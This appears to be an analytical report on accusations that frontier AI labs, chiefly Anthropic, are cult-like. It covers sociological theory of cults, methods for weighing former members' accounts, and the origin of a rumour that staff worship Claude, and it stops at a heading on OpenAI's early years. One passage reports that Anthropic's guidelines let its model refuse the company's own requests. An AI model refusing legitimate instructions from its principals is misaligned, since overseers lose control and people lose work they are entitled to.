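# Cult-like culture and insider criticism at frontier AI companies: what former employees report and how to judge it

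## What it means to call an AI company cult-like

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI or Meta. Several of these labs say their goal is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Many of their employees expect AGI to bring either enormous benefits or a catastrophe, possibly human extinction, and the labs use that expectation to recruit. Some former employees, rivals and investors call the resulting culture cult-like.

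Leaders of the labs state the belief themselves. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in a 2022 internal memo that he saw a 20 to 30 percent chance that AGI would lead to "the destruction or permanent stunting of humanity", according to a Washington Post report excerpted in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026). He also expects great benefits, and in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) repeats his earlier hope for "enormous advances" in biology, neuroscience and economic development. Someone who believes both has an obvious reason not to build AGI. The usual answer is the race argument, which holds that one's own company must stay ahead because someone less careful would otherwise lead. Anthropic began with this belief. Its seven founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leadership took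 safety too lightly, several former employees told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*.

Many of Anthropic's early staff came from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Many of its members rank AI among the gravest risks. Some of Anthropic's early money also came from prominent donors in the movement. Amodei does not identify as an effective altruist, according to a person who has worked closely with him.

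Money and belief in the mission both give employees reason to stay at a lab and speak well of it, which makes the two motives hard to tell apart. Labs pay their staff partly in shares that vest, meaning that employees come to own them in instalments, commonly over four years, and lose the rest if they leave early. *Inside the cult of Anthropic* (D'Ancona, 2026) put the average wealth of the company's 5,300 employees at $59 million at the price at which its shares began trading in November 2026, though the shares have since fallen a long way.

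### Who uses the word

Most of the prominent recent uses concern Anthropic. *The Cult of Anthropic*, by Stephanie Palazzolo in the technology news site The Information, reported that some researchers call the company's staff "cultish", meaning devoted to an ideology. Palazzolo suggested three reasons for this: Amodei's regular talks to all staff, the executives' public warnings about superintelligent AI, and a job interview that gives unusual weight to ethics. She did not name the researchers or their employers, so readers can't tell whether they work at labs that compete with Anthropic for talent.

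The most widely repeated phrase comes from an unnamed major investor in Anthropic. *How Dario Amodei Spread Anthropic's Religion and Stirred Up Silicon Valley* (Weinberg, Palazzolo and Efrati, 2026) quotes the investor on the company's chief executive: "He's more of a religious leader than he is a CEO." The remark follows a description of how Amodei works. He leads through long essays and messages on Slack, the company's internal chat, and leaves pay, reorganisations and most of the organisation chart to his sister Daniela, the company's president. In context, the investor seems to mean that Amodei preaches and leaves administration to others. The investor profits if Anthropic does well and has no evident motive to disparage it. But other investors complained to the same reporters that Amodei ignores advice, even from experienced technology executives, and a shareholder whose advice he ignores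 may well see him as priestly. A person close to Amodei said instead that staff can argue with him on Slack and that he answers "in good faith as a peer".

In a post from the spring of 2026, an OpenAI employee who writes under the name Roon called Anthropic an organisation that "loves and worships claude", its own AI model, and compared it to a monastery. Zvi Mowshowitz's *What is Anthropic?* reproduces the post and the replies. Roon also guessed that Claude would come to help screen applicants and write performance reviews, and so would select the people around it. Roon works for a direct rival and so has an interest in criticising Anthropic, but said that the description partly fits OpenAI as well and admitted to "quite a low bar" for what counts as worship. The post does not use the word "cult". *Anthropic's AI God Complex*, a blog post on the site Stork.AI, credits Roon with calling Anthropic's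 approach "cult-like, almost religious, dogmatic", but that phrase is not in the text Mowshowitz reproduced.

Jeremy, an Anthropic employee, replied that he grew up in what he called a "culty environment" and very rarely notices the signs of one at Anthropic. "Monasteries don't staff a department to catch god lying," he wrote. This is a good answer to the charge that staff worship the model, since Anthropic does pay people to find fault with Claude, but it doesn't show how freely staff can criticize Anthropic. Buck Shlegeris and Oliver Habryka, who work in AI safety but at neither company, thought Roon was broadly right.

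Some of the religious language comes from old quarrels. A former OpenAI leader told Weinberg and colleagues that Amodei's safety team there "felt like a priesthood". In 2019 that team had delayed a $1 billion investment from Microsoft for several months because it worried that GPT-3, a language model OpenAI had not yet trained, might turn out to be AGI. According to d'Ancona, after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms for using Claude, Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, wrote that Amodei "has a God-complex". Bill Gurley, a venture capitalist with no stake in Anthropic, said more generally that people with a "virtuous" mission can "rationalize all types of behaviors". Brad Carson, who runs a political nonprofit that Anthropic funds, attributed much of the criticism to envy.

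All these outsiders describe strong belief, and several describe a chief executive who pays little attention to people outside his circle. None of them alleges that Anthropic controls whom its staff see, what they read or whether they can leave. Some investors think Amodei is too faithful to the mission, but the company's critics in the safety movement complain of nearly the opposite, and some former allies suspect that it has abandoned the mission. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who co-founded an organisation that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is "the most likely company to get everyone killed".

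### What scholars mean by a cult

The scholarly idea nearest to the popular word is the high-control group, a group that governs much of its members' beliefs, time, relationships and ability to leave. Much of the thinking behind it goes back to the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton (1961), in *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism*. Lifton worked in Hong Kong in 1954 and 1955 with forty people, Chinese and Western, who had been through "thought reform", the Chinese Communist programme of confession and re-education. He drew from their cases eight criteria for judging any environment:

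1. Milieu control: the group controls what members see, hear, read and say.
2. Mystical manipulation: leaders provoke behaviour and feelings that appear spontaneous, in the name of a higher purpose.
3. The demand for purity: the group divides the world into pure and impure, and members live in guilt for falling short.
4. The cult of confession: members must expose their faults, including faults they do not have.
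5. The sacred science: the doctrine passes for both moral truth and science, so that a doubter is at once immoral and "unscientific".
6. Loading the language: stock phrases bring an end to thought on hard questions.
7. Doctrine over person: where a member's experience contradicts the doctrine, the experience gives way.
8. The dispensing of existence: the group decides who has a right to exist and who has none.

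Lifton warned that "facile comparisons can be misleading", because many fairly moderate environments show some of these signs. He also allowed that a place can come close to totalism and still keep "alternative paths open", and that people may grow intellectually there. In a 1989 preface, he gave a shorter test for cults: a charismatic leader whom followers increasingly worship, patterns of thought reform, and exploitation of idealistic recruits by those above them.

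Janja Lalich, a sociologist and former cult member, defines a cult as a group or movement with a "shared commitment to a charismatic leader", a transcendent ideology and high demands on what members say and do. She means the definition to be neutral, with cults ranging from benign to dangerous, and on its own it would cover a fair number of start-ups.

Her theory of how members become trapped is more discriminating. *Using the Bounded Choice Model as an Analytical Tool* (Lalich, 2004) bases the theory on a comparison of two groups and illustrates it with one of them, Heaven's Gate, whose leader and 38 followers killed themselves in California in 1997. The model has four parts. Charismatic authority ties followers to the leader. A transcendent belief system explains past, present and future, and prescribes how each member must change. Systems of control are the visible rules and sanctions,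 and systems of influence are the pressure of other members. When all four interlock, they produce a "self-sealing system" in which members take every event as confirmation of the belief. A dedicated member then absorbs the system and applies it without supervision. In this state, which Lalich calls bounded choice, the member still makes choices but can no longer imagine life outside the group.

Lalich follows the sociologist Max Weber in treating charisma as a relationship that depends on how followers regard the leader. An investor's impression of Amodei is therefore weak evidence of charisma, and how his staff treat his opinions would be much better evidence. Lalich and McLaren also hold that, although the leader is crucial, the belief system is typically what attracts people and keeps them loyal. A lab's beliefs could therefore attract staff and keep them loyal even if nobody much admired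 its chief executive.

Rosabeth Moss Kanter studied what makes demanding groups last. In *Commitment and Community* (1972) she compared nine American utopian communities of the nineteenth century that survived for a generation with twenty-one that failed sooner. The durable ones made more use of six "commitment mechanisms". Members gave things up (sacrifice) and put in property or labour that they could not take back (investment). They loosened ties to outsiders (renunciation) and built ties to one another (communion). They submitted their private selves to the group's judgement (mortification) and found a power larger than themselves in its ideas or leaders (transcendence). Unvested shares look like Kanter's investment, except that the members of her communities handed over what they already owned, whereas an employee who leaves a lab early usually gives up shares that the company had promised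 but not yet delivered.

Many sociologists of religion avoid the word "cult". Eileen Barker, who spent years studying the Unification Church (the "Moonies"), prefers "new religious movement" because "cult" leads people to disapprove of a group before they hear what it does. Her book *The Making of a Moonie* (1984) weakened the popular theory that such groups recruit through irresistible brainwashing. Roughly nine in ten people who attended the church's introductory workshops did not join, and most of those who did left within a few years.

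Lifton never liked the word "brainwashing" either. The journalist Edward Hunter had translated it from a Chinese colloquialism, and Lifton complained that it had come to suggest a "magical" method of total control over the mind. The encyclopedia entry *Extreme Influence* treats coercive persuasion as real but notes that the media use the term "brainwashing" more than scientists do. In 1987 a board of the American Psychological Association declined to accept a task force's report on coercive persuasion, saying it lacked scientific rigour.

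Lalich replies that calling cults by another name will not make them go away or help former members understand what happened to them. The two sides disagree partly because they studied different people. Barker counted everyone who came to the group, including those who soon left, while Lalich set out to explain the most dedicated followers. Both can be right, because a group may fail to keep most of the people it meets and still have a strong hold over its most committed members.

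### Strong cultures in ordinary companies

Businesses were using milder versions of these methods long before AI labs existed. Gideon Kunda's *Engineering Culture* (1992) is based on fieldwork inside a large American technology company that he called "Tech". Its managers used speeches, slogans and workshops to try to get engineers to want what the company wanted, which Kunda named "normative control". The engineers worked very hard, some of them to burnout, and many identified with the firm, but they also constantly mocked its culture. Kunda thought this irony let them comply while feeling independent. His finding makes jokes about Anthropic being a cult hard to interpret. One hiring manager there, for example, joked by text message about a "ready for the cult" interview. The manager may have a healthy distance from the company, or may have noticed a problem and accepted it.

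Jim Collins and Jerry Porras used "cult-like" almost as praise. In *Built to Last* (1994), they compared eighteen long-successful companies with less successful rivals and found cult-like cultures more often among the eighteen, such as Nordstrom, Disney and IBM. They meant cultures with a fervently held ideology, indoctrination of new staff, a demand for close fit that drives out people who do not belong, and a sense of being an elite. They wanted employees to be devoted to the company's ideology, not to one charismatic person. Their sample cannot show that such cultures cause success, because they chose the eighteen companies for having succeeded.

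Dennis Tourish, who wrote about "corporate cultism" with several co-authors, has the reverse problem. His best-known study, with Naheed Vatcha in 2005, is of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001 amid accounting fraud. They found charismatic leaders, an all-embracing vision, intense selection and socialisation of recruits, and punishment for dissent. But they studied Enron after it collapsed, when almost any feature of its culture could look like a cause. The two works describe much the same hiring and pride at companies that lasted and at one that did not, so the more telling difference is how a company treats an employee who brings bad news.

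### Whether the belief in AGI is religious

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who used to co-lead Google's AI ethics team, and the philosopher Émile P. Torres apply the charge to the goal of building AGI. They argued in a 2024 paper that the pursuit of AGI rests on seven overlapping ideologies, which they call the TESCREAL bundle: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They trace the bundle back to twentieth-century eugenics. They say its adherents look forward to a technological utopia achieved through AGI and see an apocalypse as the alternative, which gives the project a structure like that of a religion. Torres's *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL* (2026) describes efforts to build a "Digital God". Torres, who is founding an institute to oppose these ideologies and looking for funders, also has an interest in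 the dispute.

The genealogy has some merit, given where much of Anthropic's early staff and money came from. But a belief's origin does not determine whether it is true, and many secular forecasts, such as those about nuclear war, also include a catastrophe that people must act to avoid. A belief can be sincere, widely shared inside a company and still open to evidence. Amodei says he wants this and warns against thinking about AI risk "in a quasi-religious way", but that is easy for a chief executive to say and is weak evidence of how people at the company think.

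Forecasts that could have failed are better evidence, and Amodei has made some. When OpenAI built GPT-2, an early language model, in 2019, some colleagues thought it primitive. Amodei thought such models would keep improving with more data, training and computing power, and he has been right so far. His team's fear that GPT-3 might be AGI was wrong. An Anthropic executive close to him conceded to Weinberg and colleagues that the company had predicted its models' capabilities well, but had predicted less well how fast they would spread through the economy. People in a self-sealing system do not normally assess their own predictions this way.

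The belief in a large chance of extinction is harder to check, because staff can't observe the outcome in advance and can only weigh arguments and partial signs. A lab could therefore develop something like Lifton's sacred science on this question, and the way colleagues treat someone who finds the arguments weak is most informative here about whether it has.

### Six features to look for

The scholarly accounts overlap enough to yield six features that an employee could observe. The first is selection by belief, which draws on Collins and Porras's "tight fit" and Lifton's distinction between people who count and people who do not. The second is the authority of a leader, which both Lifton and Lalich describe. The third is heavy demands on time or wealth, which correspond to Kanter's sacrifice and investment. The fourth is closed information, which Lifton calls milieu control. The fifth is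 penalties for doubt, drawn from Lifton's sacred science and Tourish's account of Enron. The sixth is heavy losses on leaving, drawn from Kanter and from Lalich's bounded choice. The list omits loaded language, which Lifton says every organisation has, and forced confession, which has no close counterpart in office life.

Many start-ups combine selection by belief, an admired leader and long hours, so finding these traits at a lab is only weak evidence that it is cult-like. Penalties for doubt and difficulty leaving better distinguish a high-control group from a merely intense employer. Closed information has to be judged carefully because all frontier labs keep secrets. A confidentiality agreement, which forbids a person to disclose company information, limits what outsiders can learn about the company. This differs from milieu control, which restricts members' own access to information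 about the world and their group.

| Feature | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Selection by belief | The company rejects skilled candidates because they doubt its mission | Open sceptics of the mission join and win promotion |
| Authority of a leader | Staff drop their own judgement, even in their own field, once the leader has spoken | Staff contradict the leader in front of colleagues and sometimes change the decision |
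| Heavy claims on time or wealth | Managers treat long hours or donations as proof of loyalty | People who keep normal hours and their own money have normal careers |
| Closed information | Managers discourage staff from reading or meeting critics, or hide facts that staff need to judge the company | Staff read outside critics and debate them on company channels |
| Penalties for doubt | People who question the mission or its safety lose work, access or friends | Known doubters keep their posts and their influence |
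| High cost of leaving | Leavers lose shares they already own, their social circle or the right to criticise | Leavers keep their vested shares and friendships and speak freely |

The answers can differ within one company. Anthropic grew from seven founders to more than 5,000 employees in under six years, and a description that fitted its first researchers may be wrong for a salesperson who joined in 2026. An observation therefore needs a date and a team before it can be used as evidence for or against anything in the table.

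## How to weigh a former member's account

Most of the public evidence on the six features comes from people who have left. They know things outsiders can't see, and they often have reasons to tell the story in a particular way. Sociologists of religion have argued since the 1970s about how far to trust former members, whom they call apostates, and much of that argument also applies to companies.

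### The dispute over apostates

The dispute grew out of deprogramming. In the early 1970s parents in North America began paying people to pull their adult children out of groups such as the Unification Church and the Hare Krishnas, often by force, and to argue them out of their beliefs. The sociologist David Bromley counted 397 "coercive deprogrammings" of Unification Church members between 1973 and 1986. *The History of Credibility Attacks Against Former Cult Members* (Kent and Swanson, 2017) describes how Ted Patrick, a pioneer of deprogramming, had people sign a denunciation of their former group and, if possible, repeat it at a press conference. In Toronto in 1975 a 19-year-old Hare Krishna signed one after three nights with Patrick's team. According to the prepared text, she would have killed her parents if the group's leaders had ordered it. She rejoined within the year and said she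 had signed under duress.

Cases like hers made many sociologists suspicious of leavers in general. In 1979 Bromley, Anson Shupe and a colleague called leavers' accounts "atrocity stories" and wrote that it was often hard to establish whether a story held some truth, and that this was in any case "irrelevant". Setting the question of truth aside was defensible for people studying how such stories sway the public, but other scholars took it as a reason not to use leavers as sources of fact.

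The Oxford sociologist Bryan Wilson went furthest in discounting former members' accounts, in his December 1994 essay *Apostates and New Religious Movements*. He reasoned that someone who leaves a group has to explain both a sudden conversion and an equally sudden change of mind. A story in which the group tricked or coerced the person at a weak moment explains both and shifts the blame to former friends. Newspapers like such stories and sometimes pay for them. They also retell old ones whenever a new one appears, which makes each look better supported than it is. Wilson concluded that neither a researcher nor a court "can readily regard the apostate as a creditable or reliable source of evidence". Four years earlier he had asked only that researchers use such evidence "with circumspection".

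The milder position is sound, but the stronger one doesn't follow from the argument. A motive to embellish is a reason to check a story, but people with such a motive are still often right. People who stay also have something to justify, and at a frontier lab they may hold shares whose price depends partly on the company's reputation.

The historical examples also proved mixed. Bromley and Shupe had cited three nineteenth-century books as atrocity stories. One, published under the name Maria Monk, was fiction presented as a former nun's memoir. Another was the 1875 memoir of Ann-Eliza Young, who had left both Mormonism and her husband, the Mormon leader Brigham Young. She wrote about the Mountain Meadows massacre of 1857, in which a Mormon militia and its auxiliaries killed about 120 people, and a badly planned migration in 1856, in which at least 220 Mormons died hauling handcarts to Utah.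 Kent and Swanson show that modern historians still cite her on such matters, but historians can't check her account of her husband's almost superhuman power over her will.

Kent and Swanson examined two court cases that set former members against current ones, and found that most of what the former members said was credible while current members "often lied". Two cases can't establish how often former members are credible, but they show that a rule of never believing them would have misled a court.

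In a 1996 conference paper, Benjamin Zablocki, a sociologist at Rutgers University, compared accounts from people who had left religious communities with accounts from people who had stayed, and found the leavers at least as reliable. Benjamin Beit-Hallahmi, a psychologist at the University of Haifa, was angrier with his colleagues. He wrote that in every catastrophe involving a new religion, "allegations by hostile outsiders and detractors have been closer to reality" than any other accounts. One of his examples was Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese group that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. That spring two American scholars of religion, J. Gordon Melton and James R. Lewis, had flown to Japan at the group's expense and defended it. But Beit-Hallahmi looked at groups that ended in disaster, where people who had made dark accusations were bound to look good. Such accusers presumably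 have a worse record in the many groups where nothing terrible happened.

Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Freedom Publishing, a Scientology imprint, published Wilson's essay, and a press tied to the Unification Church published one of Shupe and Bromley's main papers on atrocity stories. Kent and Swanson's monograph appeared in the journal of the International Cultic Studies Association, which grew out of the anti-cult movement.

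Believing every former member would also be a mistake. In *Constructing cultist mind control*, Thomas Robbins used the term "epistemological manicheanism" for treating hostile former members' accounts as absolute truth while dismissing current members as insincere or deluded. Anyone who dismisses a contented Anthropic employee as brainwashed is doing this, and no evidence from inside the company could then change their mind.

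In a 1998 book he edited, Bromley later tried to sort leavers by the role they take up. A defector negotiates an exit and leaves quietly. A whistleblower brings evidence about a particular practice to an outside authority, such as a regulator. An apostate joins an organised opposition and tells their story as part of its campaign. In Bromley's account, the role open to a leaver depends a good deal on how society already regards the organisation, and he associated businesses with whistleblowers. By these definitions, most people who leave a frontier lab are defectors. A few go on to campaign for limits on their former employer, which comes close to the apostate's role. That role is a fair reason to suspect that a story was selected for effect. But the same document is equally good evidence whether it comes from a campaigner or a whistleblower.

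### How the manner of leaving changes the story

The sceptics' best evidence comes from surveys of former members. Trudy Solomon (1981) surveyed about a hundred former members of the Unification Church. Those who had been deprogrammed, or had kept in touch with anti-cult groups, were more likely to explain their membership as brainwashing or mind control. James R. Lewis found much the same in *Reconstructing the “Cult” Experience* (1986), which related former members' attitudes to how they had left and their contacts afterwards. In a later chapter, *Post-Involvement Attitudes*, he recalled a high correlation between stereotyped negative attitudes and exposure to anti-cult teaching. His survey of former members of two smaller groups found generally positive attitudes.

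One explanation is that the deprogrammers taught people what to say, and the signed statement in Toronto shows that this sometimes happened. Another is that the people who had suffered most were the most likely to seek out anti-cult groups, and that parents hired deprogrammers when a son or daughter was in the worst trouble. A survey that questions people once, after they have left, can't easily separate these explanations.

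Stuart Wright (1984), in *Post-involvement attitudes of voluntary defectors from controversial new religious movements*, set deprogramming aside and interviewed 45 people who had left by their own choice. They came from the Unification Church, the Hare Krishnas and the Children of God, and he found them through posters and newspaper advertisements at universities in the American Northeast. He asked how they now felt about their time in the group and offered four answers:

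| Answer offered | Share of the 45 who chose it |
|---|---|
| Wiser for the experience | 67% |
| Duped or brainwashed | 9% |
| Angry | 7% |
| Indifferent | Not among the figures above, which leave 17% |

Wright concluded that 91 percent regarded their participation as entirely voluntary. That figure seems to count everyone who did not pick "duped or brainwashed", including people who picked "angry" and may have doubted how voluntary it was. A few of those who called themselves wiser told him that joining had been a mistake, though they had gained something from it. The sample also favours people who were well enough to be around a university and willing to answer an advertisement. Even so, the contrast with the deprogrammed is large, which suggests that people who denounce a group in public are a poor guide to how most leavers feel about it.

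A former member's mild language doesn't prove that the group did no harm. James Beckford interviewed 26 former members of the Unification Church, mostly in Britain, for a book published in 1985. Those who had left on their own were more ambivalent than hostile, and they gave everyday reasons for leaving, such as exhaustion, poor food, constant fund-raising and rigid leaders. Yet nearly all of them had nightmares or other disturbing experiences afterwards.

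Former employees of AI companies learn ways of describing what happened from the people around them after they leave, even without the forced deprogramming that some former cult members went through. One joins a rival lab where colleagues already think the old employer is self-righteous, another joins a safety organisation whose staff think it is reckless, and a third has a lawyer who is preparing a claim. A reader should find out whether the person resigned, accepted a better offer or was dismissed, and where they went next. An account from before the new job is worth more than a later one, since the new colleagues can't have shaped it.

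### Five kinds of claim

Ann-Eliza Young was a good source on the handcarts and a poor one on her husband's powers. Most former members' accounts are similarly uneven, so their claims are easier to weigh one at a time. The examples below are invented.

| Kind of claim | Example | What can check it |
|---|---|---|
| A dated event | "On 3 March my manager cancelled the safety review." | Calendars, messages, other people who were in the room |
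| A document | "My contract forbids me to criticise the company." | The document itself, and a second copy from someone else |
| A general climate | "People there are afraid to raise doubts." | An anonymous survey of all staff; what happened to people who did raise doubts |
| Other people's motives | "The founders only care about winning." | Private messages from the time; decisions in which winning and the stated aim conflicted |
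| A cause | "The ideology is driving people out." | A comparison with similar teams or companies; the timing of departures |

A former employee can add most about events and documents, because one good record may settle the matter. But even a genuine contract shows only what the company could do to someone who leaves, not whether it ever did so.

Organisational climate is employees' shared perception of how their workplace treats them and what it rewards. One person can report their own fear and perhaps that of a team of ten, but that leaves out nearly everyone at a company with thousands of employees. A former employee who says "everyone was afraid" is generalising from the people they talked to, who probably felt the same way. Several accounts from different teams and years are much better evidence, and a survey with a high response rate would be better still.

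Former colleagues can report what a founder said and did, but they have to infer why. They can do this somewhat better than outsiders because they heard the founder's tone and saw the small decisions, though leaving on bad terms can distort their judgment. Explaining why employees leave is harder still, because pay, exhaustion, a new manager and a rival's offer can all be reasons, and someone who resigned over the mission knows only their own case firsthand.

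Proving one claim in a former member's account doesn't prove the others. If a former employee produces an authentic contract, that proves the contract exists and gives some reason to believe the person is honest, but it doesn't show that they are right about what the chief executive thinks.

### Testing the source

How close the person was to the events matters most. A researcher who attended a meeting can report what happened there, while one who heard about it at lunch can report only what they were told. Seniority helps with some questions and hurts with others. Executives know why the board made a decision, but they are often the last to learn that their staff are afraid of them.

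Notes made at the time are the best protection against a changing memory. John Dean, the White House lawyer who testified against President Nixon in June 1973, had kept no diary and reconstructed events partly from newspaper cuttings. Nixon had secretly taped the conversations Dean described, and in 1981 the psychologist Ulric Neisser compared the testimony with the transcripts. Dean's account of a meeting nine months earlier was wrong about most of what people had said and exaggerated his own part, but he was right that there was a cover-up and that Nixon knew about it. A former employee's memory of conversations at a lab several years ago should probably be treated the same way. It may convey the substance of a dispute quite well, but the exact words are not a sound basis for an argument unless a message or note supports them.

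Delay can distort memories as well as erase them. Someone who speaks three years after leaving, unlike someone who speaks after a week, has read later news about the company and may remember early doubts as firmer than they were. But people can have good reasons to wait, such as a contract, a visa or a share sale, so a delay is more a reason to doubt the details than to doubt the person.

Giving up a lot to speak out is good evidence of sincerity. An employee who forfeits money to keep the right to criticise a company, for example, very likely means what they say. But sincere people can misjudge things, and speaking out can also bring rewards, such as a large audience, a book contract, donors for a new organisation or a welcome at a rival. Anonymous critics give up less and gain less, but readers can't weigh their motives and have to rely on a reporter who knows who they are.

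A second witness adds much support only if neither witness got the story from the other. Former colleagues often stay friends, share lawyers and read the same articles, so one may have borrowed a striking phrase that both use. But if they separately mention an odd detail that nobody has published, they probably both saw it.

The company's reply is also evidence. A denial that addresses the specific disputed fact and includes records can refute an allegation. An admission, or a quiet change to the disputed policy, usually confirms more than another critic could. A statement that the company values open debate is very weak evidence, because nearly every company would issue one. Attacks on the former employee's character are also uninformative. The sociologist Lewis Coser, whom Kent and Swanson quote, wrote in 1956 that a group must fight a renegade "with all its might" because the renegade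 threatens its boundaries, and this holds whether or not the renegade is right. Silence is ambiguous, since employment law and privacy often prevent a company from discussing an individual.

### What the number of critics can show

Suppose five former employees of one lab denounce it in the same year. Whether that is a lot depends on how many people left and how free they were to talk. The likelihood ratio makes the question exact. It is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if the claim is false:

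likelihood ratio = P(evidence, if the claim is true) ÷ P(evidence, if the claim is false)

Multiplying the odds that a claim is true before seeing the evidence by the ratio gives the odds after seeing it. Someone who starts at odds of 1 to 4, or 20 percent, and sees evidence with a ratio of 10 should move to 10 to 4, or about 71 percent. Evidence with a ratio of 1 should leave the odds unchanged.

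Two hypothetical companies each lose 500 people a year. At the first, few departing employees are disillusioned, and those few talk fairly freely. At the second, many are disillusioned, but exit contracts keep nearly all of them quiet.

| Invented figures | Contented company | Disillusioned company |
|---|---|---|
| People who leave in a year | 500 | 500 |
| Leavers who are disillusioned | 25 | 150 |
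| Share of those who speak publicly | 20% | 3% |
| Expected number of public critics | 5 | 4.5 |
| Chance of exactly five critics | 19.6% | 17.4% |

The last row assumes that each disillusioned leaver decides independently whether to speak. If the claim is that the company is the second one, which has six times as many disillusioned leavers as the first, then five critics give a likelihood ratio of 17.4 ÷ 19.6, or about 0.89. Someone who began at 50 percent should move to 47 percent. The number of critics barely distinguishes the two companies, and here it is slight evidence for the one with fewer disillusioned leavers.

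This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the people who speak publicly differ from those who don't. The public doesn't know what share of leavers are unhappy or what share of unhappy leavers speak out, and sees only the product of the two. Here that product is 1 percent of all leavers at one company and 0.9 percent at the other. For the same reason, a year with little public criticism is equally weak evidence of contentment.

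Other evidence would easily distinguish the two companies. Suppose a researcher picked 20 of the 500 leavers at random and all of them answered frankly in confidence. The researcher would expect to find one disillusioned person at the contented company and six at the other. Finding six would be about a thousand times more probable at the disillusioned company. Lifting the contracts would also help. If leavers from the second company then spoke as readily as those from the first, about 30 critics a year would come forward.

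What critics report can matter far more than how many critics there are. If even one former employee publishes a contract with a non-disparagement clause, which forbids criticising the company, that is very strong evidence that the company used such a clause, because a genuine copy could hardly exist otherwise. One person's statement that people are afraid to speak is much weaker evidence, because among 500 former employees of almost any company, somebody would probably say the same.

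### The rumour that Anthropic staff worship Claude

In September 2026, news sites in several countries repeated a claim that some engineers at Anthropic worship Claude. Tracing the reports back turns up very little evidence. On 18 September, Tech Times UK's *Anthropic Engineers Are 'Worshipping' Claude as a Digital God* (2026) presented the rumour as fact in its headline, although its summary called the reports "unverified". The article also linked the rumour to separate stories about 90-hour weeks at AI companies and chatbot users with delusions, and suggested that pressure at the labs was pushing staff towards extreme behaviour. The Greek site iefimerida carried the rumour on 27 September, in Konstantinos Tsavalos's *Οι προγραμματιστές που «λατρεύουν» το Claude σαν θεό* ("The programmers who 'worship' Claude like a god") (2026).

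Tech Times UK got the story from Futurism. In Futurism's *Cult of Anthropic Insiders Rumored to Be Worshipping Claude as a God*, Tangermann (2026) credited it to Sean Thomas of The Spectator. Thomas had reported a rumour circulating in Silicon Valley, and he began his comment on it with "If true". In the passage on the rumour, Tangermann cites no witness, gives no date and does not describe the worship.

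The New York Post ran a similar story on 16 September, which RT en Español, the Russian state broadcaster's Spanish service, summarised in *La devoción casi religiosa por Claude en Anthropic ya preocupa* (2026). The summary attributes the warnings to people with inside information, but the critics it names are outsiders. The most prominent is Pedro Domingos, a professor at the University of Washington, who called Anthropic a sect that recruits the people most inclined to join one. He may have good reasons, but he is giving an outsider's opinion on climate and motive.

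The summary also reports several events, and the one that sounds most like worship is a "funeral" that it says Anthropic employees held for Claude 3 Sonnet, a model the company retired in July 2025. The funeral did take place, in San Francisco that August, but Wired reported on it at the time and described it as the work of Claude's fans. At some point in the retelling, the fans were replaced by employees, so a party that reflected the model's following was treated as evidence about the company's staff.

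An older version of the claim can be traced to a post by the OpenAI employee Roon, which was circulating by early May 2026, when someone copied it to a public discussion group. Roon argued largely from Anthropic's published guidelines for Claude, which allow the model to refuse the company's own requests, and reported no act of worship that anyone had seen. In the exchange that Mowshowitz preserved, Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character at Anthropic, replied that the things Roon cited came from concern about how a model's traits carry over from one situation to another, and were not evidence of worship. Roon agreed with much of this and later admitted to "poetic/rhetorical flourishes". It is unknown whether Thomas's rumour comes from that post.

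The rumour fails nearly every test of a source. Nobody has come forward to say they saw the worship, so we can't examine a witness's notes or ask what they gained or lost by talking. The later articles don't corroborate the first, because they copied it. Askell and her colleague Jeremy issued denials, but both have an interest in the company's reputation, and they were replying to Roon months before the September articles. The likelihood ratio is close to 1, because a company with a famous model, a reputation for earnestness and rivals who joke about its religion would attract this rumour whether or not any engineer prayed to Claude.

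Versions of it will probably keep appearing. In November, Creative Good's *The cult* (2026), a newsletter post about AI worship and Anthropic's stock-market debut, quoted a line from The New Yorker: "Some people have begun worshiping the machine." Sam Kriss, who wrote the line, was discussing Silicon Valley in general.

The claim could still be true in some form, since a few of Anthropic's thousands of employees may well revere Claude. To draw any conclusion about the company from that, an outsider would need to know how managers and colleagues treat employees who don't revere it.

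## OpenAI's early years, 2015 to 2021

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco. Its founders included Elon Musk, the programmer Greg Brockman, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator. They couldn't match the high pay that Google and Facebook offered the people they wanted to hire, so they offered freedom to publish and a part in something historic. In the founding announcement, which Contrary Research quotes, they promised "to build value for everyone rather than shareholders". According to *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, the pitch to employees was "You're going to save the world", and programmers took significant pay cuts to join.

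The pay was low only by the standards of the field. The New York Times found in the lab's tax filing that OpenAI paid Sutskever more than $1.9 million in 2016, and he said he had turned down several times as much elsewhere. The founders relied on money as well as idealism. In November 2015, according to messages in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, they were considering a non-profit salary plus Y Combinator stock, which Musk thought would muddy people's incentives. The same plan required the board's consent before the lab released any technology that might endanger humanity, and researchers' employment contracts were to mention this rule. A few weeks later, Altman heard that DeepMind, Google's AI lab, was preparing counteroffers. He suggested raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year, although he thought the mission motivated them all.

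Donors gave OpenAI about $137 million in its first four years, roughly a third of it from Musk, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. Training large models cost far more. In 2019 OpenAI set up a "capped-profit" company under the non-profit, which limited what investors could earn, and Microsoft invested $1 billion. In its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2020, the non-profit still described its goal as benefiting humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

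### The charter and Karen Hao's profile

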